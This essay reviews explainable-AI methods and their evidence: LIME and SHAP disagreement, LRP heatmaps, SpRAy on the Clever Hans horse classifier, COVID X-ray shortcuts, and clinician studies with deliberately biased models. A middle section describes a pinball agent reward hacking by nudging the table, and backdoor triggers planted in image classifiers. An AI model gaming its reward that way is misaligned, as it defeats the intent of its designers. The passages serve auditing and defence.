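Jessica Hullman, writing on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, describes a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg about a more general result for generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each feature. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution correctly in the simplest GAMs, which have no interactions. Extended Shapley values can also report interactions, and they recover the model if they include interactions as large as any it contains. For Anna's bank, they would give +20 for income, −10 for debt and +20 for the combination, which is a much better account than 30 and 0. But 20 features have 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples, so a complete explanation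 soon becomes too long to read. Hullman concludes that the guarantees hold where people least need an explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments provide some practical evidence for LIME. They first trained readable models that used at most 10 features for any input, so they knew which features LIME should find. It found more than 90% of them on average. They then used LIME on a classifier that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On new web pages about religion, the classifier was only 57% accurate. A version trained without many of these words was less accurate on the original test data (89%) but more accurate on the new pages (69%).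 People with no machine-learning training could usually pick the better classifier from the explanations, although the worse one had scored higher on the original test data.

In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and almost half the students had thought of snow before seeing an explanation. Still, the results suggest that LIME can help people find a spurious feature when it is a visible part of the input and they recognise it as irrelevant. An unexpected combination of ordinary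 features, like Anna's income and debt, would be harder to spot.

### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists from technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists were concerned when the most important features, their order or their signs differed, but not when only the numbers did, since the methods use different scales. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one counting a bankruptcy against the applicant and the other counting it in the applicant's favour.

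Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. One of them, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and stricter versions also require the same rank or sign. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a US dataset for predicting reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally greater on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. It was greatest for news articles, where most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, but almost 0 between Integrated Gradients and another gradient method.

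In an online study, 25 people (24 according to the paper's introduction) compared pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. They saw at least some disagreement in 96% of cases and then said which explanation they would rely on. Kernel SHAP was a favourite, chosen about two thirds of the time. In 86% of answers, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to decide.

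Two explanation methods can disagree and both be right, because they may measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of small changes to an input, while SHAP compares the input with an average. LIME and Kernel SHAP remove features in similar ways, so they may agree because they share the same errors. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could spare practitioners some confusion, but it might also remove a useful warning, since explanations that agree more aren't necessarily more faithful.

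### How data scientists use the tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists could use SHAP or a GAM to find common faults. They interviewed six practitioners about problems in their daily work and built these problems into a task based on 1994 US census data, in which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Eleven employees of a large technology company took part. Six worked with a GAM and its charts, and five with SHAP explanations of a less readable model.

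| Problem | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|
| For 10% of the high earners, the age was replaced by the average, 38 | 4 |
| The 1994 data may not suit current incomes | 10 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |
| Two features contained the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours fell into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Twenty misclassified people were too few to suggest improvements | 8 |

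Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Kaur and colleagues asked directly about the feature involved in each problem, for example how age related to income, and counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as finding the problem. Someone searching for an unknown fault would not have these prompts. One participant noticed the jump at age 38 and could not explain it, but accepted it because the chart showed it clearly.

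The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This group was less confident in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but rated the explanations about as reasonable. Few people in any group voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tools, and about two thirds of participants leaned towards deploying the model. Participants had no hands-on access to the data, so the survey may underestimate what a careful analyst would find. Those who used the GAM read the charts more accurately and reported less mental effort than those who used SHAP. They were also more sceptical of the model when the feature names were rearranged.

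### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, organisations should design models people can read from the start, rather than use black-box models and then try to explain them. She thinks explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice and can cause great harm. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation always matches what the model does. Anna's bank could publish its four scores. Post-hoc explanations are also open to abuse. Krishna and colleagues note that researchers have shown a model's owner can manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations.

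On Kaur and colleagues' census data, the GAM was right for 90.7% of people and the less readable model for 90.4%, so the usual objection that complex models are often more accurate did not apply. Many loan models use tables with a modest number of meaningful columns, and for these a lender should at least try a readable model before settling for SHAP. People can still miss faults in a readable model, as did the participant who accepted the jump at age 38 while using the GAM.

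Readable models also stop being readable as they grow. A GAM with many interactions has too many charts to study, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that linear models with thousands of features are also hard to read. They argue for methods that can explain any model, partly because many of the best classifiers are not readable. This argument is stronger for photographs and text than for loans, because a single pixel or word means little by itself and the most accurate models combine very many of them.

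## A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

A developer who wants to find spurious features in an image classifier usually has to use post-hoc explanations. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the best-known successes of this approach. A classifier that did well on a standard benchmark turned out to recognise many horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

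They called this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that became famous in Berlin in the early 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic. Hans was reacting to the questioner's body language. In machine learning, the term means getting right answers through a spurious feature.

### Two classifiers with the same score

The benchmark, PASCAL VOC 2007, contains 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to compare a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet with an older Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier describes small patches of the image by their edges, summarises these descriptions for eight regions of the image and computes a weighted sum. Average precision on horses, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse photographs above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. From these scores alone, the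 two seem about equally good at recognising horses.

The network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps often marked the lower left corner, where a small tag named the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, because they came from the same horse-themed website. The tags were in both the training and test images, so relying on them raised the test score. The dataset had been in use for almost a decade before anyone noticed.

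Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited photographs to check whether the tag mattered. When they removed it from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". Across the test images, the Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses with tags than of those without, while the network showed little difference. These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they show directly how changing the input affects the output, without depending on the explanation method being right.

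The tag wasn't the classifier's only shortcut. It recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the classifier's score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. Suppose neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, and input i contributed zᵢⱼ to its activation. The contribution is usually the input's value times the weight of the connection. Input i then receives

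Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where the sum over k covers all the inputs of neuron j. As an example, take a tiny network with two inputs, a tag with value 2 and a horse with value 1, and two neurons between the inputs and the output:

| | From the tag | From the horse | Activation | Weight to output | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Neuron B | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

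The score is 8 + 2 = 10, so A has relevance 8 and B has relevance 2. Three quarters of A's activation came from the tag, so the tag receives 6 of A's 8 units and the horse receives 2. The tag and the horse each receive 1 of B's 2 units. In total, the tag receives 7 units and the horse receives 3.

The relevances add up to 10 at every layer, a property called conservation that resembles completeness in Integrated Gradients. In this example, LRP gives the same answer as multiplying each input by its gradient. If the tag's value rose by 1, the score would rise by 3.5, so the tag's value of 2 gives it a relevance of 2 × 3.5 = 7.

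When contributions have opposite signs, the basic rule can assign shares much larger than the relevance being divided. If two inputs contribute +6 and −5 to a neuron with relevance 1, they receive +6 and −5. Researchers therefore use variants. LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator to limit the size of the shares. LRP-αβ divides the positive and negative parts separately, and with the common setting α = 2 and β = −1, the two inputs would receive +2 and −1. The choice of rule changes the heatmap even when the model stays the same. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different rules for their two classifiers, so some of the difference between the heatmaps may come from the rules.

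### SpRAy: sorting the heatmaps of a whole dataset

A person can study a few dozen heatmaps but not a hundred thousand. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person only has to look at the groups. It has five steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same size, here a grid of 20 × 20 cells.
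3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it. This produces a network of links, in which maps that reflect the same strategy should be closely connected.
4. Estimate the number of groups from this network, using the eigenvalues described below, and assign each map to a group.
5. Look at the images and maps in each group and work out what they have in common.

Step 4 uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between maps i and j, and D is a diagonal matrix with the total strength of each map's links. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, if four maps form two separate pairs, each joined by a link of strength 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups are rarely completely separate. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1,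 2 and 2.1. The large jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, still suggests two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, there were clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues, and SpRAy found four groups:

- The classifier relied on the horse and rider.
- It relied on the tag in upright photographs.
- It relied on hurdles and other parts of a riding competition.
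- It relied on the tag in wide photographs.

The photographs themselves formed only one main group, so sorting them by appearance would not have isolated the tag. The neural network's heatmaps also formed only one main group. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found the tag by looking at heatmaps one at a time, so the horse example shows that SpRAy can recover a known fault. A person still had to recognize that the tag and the hurdles were not part of a horse.

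### Aeroplanes and the padding around them

Using SpRAy, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a problem in the neural network that had seemed sound. The network's heatmaps for aeroplanes fell into unusually distinct groups, and in one small group the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

The cause was a routine step in preparing the images. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers filled the missing space by repeating the pixels at the border. In photos of planes in the sky, this usually produced smooth blue bands, and the network learned to treat smooth bands as evidence of an aeroplane.

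They tested this by filling the space in other ways. Random noise lowered the network's aeroplane score the most, and plain sky blue lowered it much less. They also added smooth bands to pictures without aeroplanes. A suitable constant colour raised the aeroplane score compared with other fillings, and the effect was stronger when the bands were above and below the picture than at the sides. The network usually recognised the planes themselves, so it did not depend mainly on the padding. The fault was therefore milder than the horse classifier's reliance on the tag, and a test that only counted wrong answers might have missed it.

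### The pinball agent that nudged the table

Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a neural network that had learned to play the Atari game *Video Pinball* from the score. It played better than people, but after long training its heatmaps no longer marked the flippers, the paddles a player uses to hit the ball.

In the recorded games, the agent moved the ball only by nudging the table, which the game allows in moderation. It guided the ball through a passage at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. It then moved the ball to the left side and sent it through another scoring passage repeatedly. On a real table, a few strong pushes would have ended the turn.

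Researchers now call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that the people who defined the reward did not intend. Lapuschkin and colleagues compare the horse classifier to an agent in another game that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The comparison is limited because the horse classifier gives wrong answers when the tag is missing, so photographs from another source would expose it. The pinball agent maximised the score, so no test based on that score would count its play as a failure, and recognising the problem required knowing how people are meant to play pinball.

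The heatmaps' contribution is also less clear here. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that one game with heatmaps is enough to see that the agent ignores the flippers, while an observer without heatmaps would have to watch many more games. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what people notice, so testing it would require a user study. A more direct check of the agent would be to erase the flippers from the screen and see whether it plays differently.

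### From finding artefacts to removing them

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended SpRAy to ImageNet. Its 1,000 classes were too many to compare eigenvalues by hand, so they computed a score for how clearly the groups in each class separate. They then checked 103 classes by eye to see whether high scores pointed to real faults. The highest scores were a good indicator of a suspicious feature, but a low score didn't rule one out.

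The features they found included a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks and the heads of mannequins wearing stoles. A person still has to judge the results, as the class "swimming trunks" shows. Its two most distinct groups contained perfectly good pictures of swimming trunks, and only the third contained the suspicious feature, men's bare upper bodies.

They also tested SpRAy on a fault they had planted. For each of the ten digits in MNIST, they coloured 20% of that digit's images and trained a network on the result. SpRAy clearly separated the coloured images for six digits. It gave no sign of the fault for the digit 8, even though the network tended to label coloured digits "8". A model may therefore have a fault even when SpRAy finds none.

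Once a developer knows about an artefact, Anders and colleagues offer two ways to correct the model. The first adds the artefact to images of other classes and continues training, so that it no longer indicates the right answer. A copyright tag would then appear on cars and boats as well as horses. The second needs no retraining. It looks for a direction v in the network's internal activations that separates images with the artefact from images without it, and replaces each activation a with

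h(a) = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of clean images. If a tagged image measures 5 along v and the clean average is 1, the correction sets it to 1 and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. This assumes that nothing useful lies along v, which may not be true. Anders and colleagues report that both methods significantly reduce Clever Hans behaviour.

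In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five correction methods under harder conditions, with few images and a spurious feature that almost always predicted the right answer, even in the data they used to choose settings. Methods that used explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds training images altered to break the link between the spurious feature and the answer. Bender also led the 2023 paper that introduced this method, so an independent replication would be valuable.

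The other four methods require someone to label which images contain the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender tried producing these labels with SpRAy, but it worked poorly for complex features and very rare groups of images. This is a serious limitation because labelling by hand is often impractical. Their choice of settings was also unreliable because so few images lacked the usual link between feature and answer. A developer with little data may therefore find a shortcut but be unable to tell which correction works best.

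### Watermarks that a model has not learned to use

All of this work assumes that a heatmap marks a watermark because the model relies on that watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Feature salience*, suspecting that attribution methods may mark watermarks simply because they are bright and have sharp edges.

They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and made three training sets. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so a model could use it as a shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about which animal was pictured. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on versions of each set.

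The networks trained on the first set did learn the shortcut. Clark and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. It was 0.92 on test images with the same link between watermark and animal as in training, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. If attribution reflected what the networks had learned, it should have assigned the watermark much more importance in these networks than in the others.

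To check this, the researchers divided the average attribution on the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 2 means the watermark's pixels received twice as much attribution as the average pixel. The table gives the mean ratios for cats and dogs combined, with an edge detector for comparison.

| Method | Watermark was a shortcut | Watermark on half of each animal | No watermarks in training |
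|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge detector (no model involved) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

When they removed the watermark from the same test images, the values fell to about 1. Across the five attribution methods, whether a test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²). Whether the watermark had been a shortcut in training or equally common on both animals explained only 2% to 3%. The methods assigned the watermark the most importance in networks trained without any watermarks.

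The results also depended on which numbers stood for bright and dark. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the scale reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest colour and 0 for the brightest. The pictures looked the same and the networks did about as well, but LRP-ε now gave the bright watermark less importance than it gave the same pixels without the watermark, while LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more. One likely reason is that the basic LRP rule, like gradient × input, gives little relevance to pixels with small values.

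One weakness of the study as a test of the 2019 method is that Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every attribution before averaging. A network that has learned "watermark means dog" might give the watermark positive relevance for dogs and negative relevance for cats, while another network's signs might be mixed. Absolute values would hide this difference, as they did for Integrated Gradients in the randomisation tests. Clark and colleagues used them to measure importance regardless of class, but the study doesn't show whether signed maps would have separated the networks better.

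A high attribution to the watermark may also be faithful even when the watermark carries no information about the animal. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 on test images where the watermark appeared mostly on dogs. The watermark therefore affected their outputs, and a faithful map should give it some relevance. Clark and colleagues ask whether a feature is informative about the right answer, not whether the model responds to it. But someone looking for shortcuts wants to know which features the model has learned to use as evidence, and in these results the size of the attribution reveals very little about that.

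The 2019 experiments give some evidence that LRP does respond to the model. The neural network's maps marked the horse and not the tag, even though they came from LRP-αβ, one of the methods that Clark and colleagues tested. However, the horse tag was small, while the watermark's pixels covered about 12% of the image. Another experiment used the Atari game *Breakout*, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball and can dig a tunnel through the wall. Lapuschkin and colleagues saved a network 200 times during training and computed heatmaps for the same 500 frames each time. The ball gained relevance first, then the paddle, and the tunnel after about 50 rounds of training. Because the frames were identical, their brightness and edges can't explain the change.

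The main finding about horses doesn't depend on this dispute, because removing the tag made the classifier miss the horse, and pasting it onto a car produced the answer "horse". The tests with different padding support the aeroplane finding in the same way. It is still uncertain how often a marked watermark would affect the classifier's answer if someone checked every one. SpRAy may have the same problem, because a conspicuous feature that appears in a fifth of the images could form its own group even if the model barely uses it.

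### What an auditor could take from the horse case

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a problem that nobody had told them to look for, as an alignment audit would have to do. They had missed the padding when they checked by hand, but noticed it when they used SpRAy. They could then edit the pictures to confirm their suspicion.

But the tag and the padding were already in the data they had. SpRAy can only group heatmaps for images that someone supplies, so if the tag had appeared only after the classifier went into use, there would have been no heatmaps showing it to group. Anders and colleagues describe a related problem with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a model. The attacker adds a small pattern to images of many kinds and gives them all the same false label. The images with the trigger are usually no longer in the dataset after training.

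When the affected images are available, a backdoor can be easier to find than an ordinary shortcut. Anders and colleagues added the same small grey patch to images in two versions of a dataset. In one, they patched pictures from across the dataset and relabelled them all "aeroplane", and in the other they patched a quarter of the real aeroplanes. A method that looks for outliers in the network's activations found the relabelled pictures perfectly, but did little better than chance on the real aeroplanes. A frog labelled "aeroplane" differs from the rest of its class far more than an aeroplane with a grey patch does. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the method would also score near chance if the network had never learned to use the patch on real aeroplanes.

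Nobody was trying to hide the horse classifier's reliance on the copyright tag. A model's owner can manipulate its heatmaps, just as they can manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations, according to research that Anders and colleagues cite. An owner could in principle make this classifier's heatmaps highlight the horse instead of the tag, but the classifier would still answer "horse" if someone pasted the tag onto a car.

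## Heatmaps for doctors reading chest X-rays

Heatmaps are meant to help doctors decide whether to rely on an image classifier's answer. A doctor usually has only that answer, whereas a developer who suspects that the classifier uses a shortcut can edit the image and run the classifier again. Chest X-rays are a good test of whether heatmaps help, because researchers have studied both the shortcuts that models learn from these images and how clinicians respond to the heatmaps.

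### COVID-19 detectors that relied on the source of the image

In 2020, many researchers reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested whether such networks had learned to recognise the disease. They had noticed that many training sets took all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering on the images, would predict the diagnosis perfectly.

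Researchers had published instructions for making these networks but not the trained networks, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. DeGrave and colleagues therefore built a representative network and hundreds of slightly different versions of it. Their first dataset followed the common practice, combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. The second dataset seemed much better because all the images came from the region of Valencia in Spain, although the COVID-19 images came from several hospitals and the others from just one.

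The networks did well on new images from the dataset used to train them. But those trained on the first dataset lost half their predictive performance on the Valencia images, and those trained on the Valencia images did poorly on the first dataset. Simpler networks had the same problem. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so patients whose infection left no trace on the X-ray were probably not the cause.

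To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues computed saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images, here X-rays of patients without COVID-19, instead of using one black image. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked the letters labeling the left or right side of the body, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

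They then used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Theirs learned to make an X-ray without COVID-19 resemble the COVID-19 images, and a matching network learned to do the reverse. Converting an image and then converting it back had to reproduce the original, which kept the two versions similar. The GAN made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also frequently added or removed letters and altered the borders. The COVID-19 detectors' outputs usually changed when they were given the converted images. This shows that the GAN had altered features that the detectors used, but not which alterations mattered.

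They therefore edited individual features by hand. The table shows how three edits changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 and how many of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect in the same direction. The multipliers come from their reported changes in log odds (−5.63, +13.85 and +6.57), and the patch counts come from their p-values.

| Edit | Effect on the predicted odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
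|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 image receives the letter from an image without COVID-19 | Divided by about 280 | 0 |
| Image without COVID-19 receives the letter from a COVID-19 image | Multiplied by about 1,000,000 | 4 |
| Shoulders in an image without COVID-19 moved to the top corners | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 |

Multiplying the odds by a million takes a prediction from 1,000 to 1 against COVID-19 to 1,000 to 1 in favour. These are single examples, and most random patches would have contained ordinary tissue rather than another bright letter. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments suggest that a conspicuous object may attract attribution whatever the model has learned. But swapping the letters moved the two predictions in opposite directions, which suggests that the detector had learned the style of the letter and wasn't merely responding to any bright object.

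Testing the detectors at a new hospital revealed a problem, but it would not have revealed every shortcut. Patients' positions differed in similar ways in both datasets, so a detector that relied on position could still do well at the second hospital. DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex equally well in images from elsewhere. If more men than women in both places had COVID-19, a detector could use sex as a shortcut and pass the external test. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of the disease.

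DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every hospital in a study should supply images both with and without COVID-19, and that changing the data mattered far more than changing the network's design. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to check a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. The researchers used "detectives", networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, and tested whether these could separate the COVID-19 images from the rest. They found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available dataset compiled by computer scientists, but none of these in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method needs a detective for each shortcut, so it can find only the kinds of shortcut that someone has already thought of.

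### How closely heatmaps match radiologists' outlines

Heatmaps are harder to judge when they mark roughly the right part of a lung than when they mark something obviously suspicious, such as a letter in the corner. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heatmaps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LRP, with outlines drawn by radiologists. It covered ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and support devices like tubes and pacemakers.

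Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings independently, and their agreement with the reference served as the human benchmark. The researchers turned each heatmap into a region by keeping only the values above a threshold, and measured how well it matched the reference by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both regions / area inside at least one of them

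For example, if two regions cover 100 squares each and share 50, the IoU is 50/150, or about 0.33. The second measure, the hit rate, is the share of images in which the heatmap's highest value lies inside the reference outline. A heatmap can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In one X-ray showing fluid around the lungs, the IoU was only 0.078, but the highest value was inside the outline.

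Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods. In the July 2022 version of the preprint, its average IoU was still 26.6% worse than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The IoU gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). It did worst compared with the radiologists on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places, as might be expected from its coarse maps.

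The radiologists knew which findings each image contained, while the model had to predict them. To keep the comparison fair, Saporta and colleagues only counted images in which the model had detected the finding, so wrong answers don't explain the poor matches. For support devices, the model's AUROC was 0.969, close to perfect, but the highest value in the heatmap fell on the device only 36% of the time. The model may have recognised the devices by something else in the image, or it may have used the devices and Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell which.

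### Why agreement with an expert is the wrong goal

If a COVID-19 detector relies on letters on the X-ray, a faithful heatmap would mark those letters and score badly against a radiologist's outline. Agreement with experts therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and choosing the explanation method with the best score may mean choosing the one most likely to hide a fault.

In *The XAI alignment problem*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue that researchers should stop using plausibility as a goal. They say people assume that an explanation truthfully reflects how the model reached its decision, and that a reasonable explanation goes with a reasonable decision. Tuning explanations to look plausible can make both assumptions false.

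Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and its heatmaps look plausible for 72 of those 80 and for 6 of the 20 it gets wrong. A doctor who sees a plausible heatmap can expect the model to be right 92% of the time (72 of 78), compared with 36% (8 of 22) when the heatmap looks implausible. The heatmap is useful because it looks implausible more often when the model is wrong. Now suppose a researcher makes the heatmaps look more plausible, so that 18 of the 20 wrong answers also get plausible ones. The model is then right for 72 of the 90 patients with plausible heatmaps, or 80%, the same rate the doctor would expect without a heatmap.

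Jin and colleagues would instead evaluate whether explanations are faithful, and whether they look more plausible when the model's decisions are better. Saporta and colleagues' results hint that this is possible, since Grad-CAM matched the outlines better when the model was more confident. But a model can be confident and wrong, so this is weak evidence that a doctor could use the maps to catch errors.

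Jin and colleagues also object that a heatmap leaves out most of an explanation. In their work with neurosurgeons, a heatmap might mark part of a brain scan, and the doctor had to work out which property of that area mattered and why it suggested a high-grade tumour. Doctors can do this easily when they already consider the marked area important, but they have no knowledge to draw on if the model has found a real but unknown sign of disease in healthy-looking tissue. The researchers therefore want explanations that describe the relevant feature as well as its location. Their paper reports no new experiment, but parts of its argument are based on their earlier user studies.

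Plausibility remains a common measure in medical imaging. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) introduces a chest X-ray classifier designed to be easier to explain and uses the hit rate against Saporta and colleagues' outlines. *XRelevanceCAM* (2024) treats surgeons' greater trust in explanations closer to clinical knowledge as an advantage.

### Clinicians who received advice from biased models

The best evidence on whether heatmaps protect patients comes from a randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia,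 heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

Each participant first judged two cases without AI, then six with an AI model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw heatmaps. The heatmaps for the age-biased model marked areas outside the lungs, such as low-density bones, because the researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented it as a pneumonia detector.

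Without AI, participants' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed when they had the model's predictions.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models hurt clinicians' performance much more than the standard model helped it. Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the result is consistent with a modest benefit, no benefit or slight harm. Even when shown heatmaps that highlighted bones for a question about the lungs, clinicians on average did considerably worse than they had without AI.

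On these averages, a hospital would be better off without the AI if more than about a fifth of its predictions were as biased as those in the study. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about a third. Both figures are uncertain because the effects used to calculate them are uncertain, but they illustrate why it is important to find a faulty model before clinicians use it.

The study used written cases, and a doctor with a real patient might take more time or ask a colleague. The biases were also unusually crude, but that should have made them easier to notice, so the result suggests that heatmaps are a poor safeguard against subtler ones. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it implies. Someone who sees the collarbones highlighted has to infer that the model is estimating age, and that age is the wrong reason to diagnose pneumonia.

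### When explanations increase reliance on wrong advice

Heatmaps did not measurably worsen over-reliance in Jabbour and colleagues' study, but experiments with other kinds of explanation have found that explanations can worsen it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out a weakness in earlier studies that seemed to favour explanations. In one of these, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with AI explanations, while the AI alone reached 87%. When the AI is so much better than the people, anything that makes them agree with it improves their results, so the improvement doesn't show whether they learned to recognise its mistakes.

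Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the average participant. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a US law school admission test. All of them saw the AI's recommendation, and some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words or, for the logic questions, a written argument. People with AI advice did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on just showing how confident the AI was. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

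In a pilot study, the researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both possible answers. This increased reliance on wrong advice, but by less than highlighting only the evidence for the AI's answer did, perhaps because people read on and noticed the evidence for the other answer. In the main study, they tested a system that highlighted both sides only when the AI was unsure, but it did not significantly improve accuracy either.

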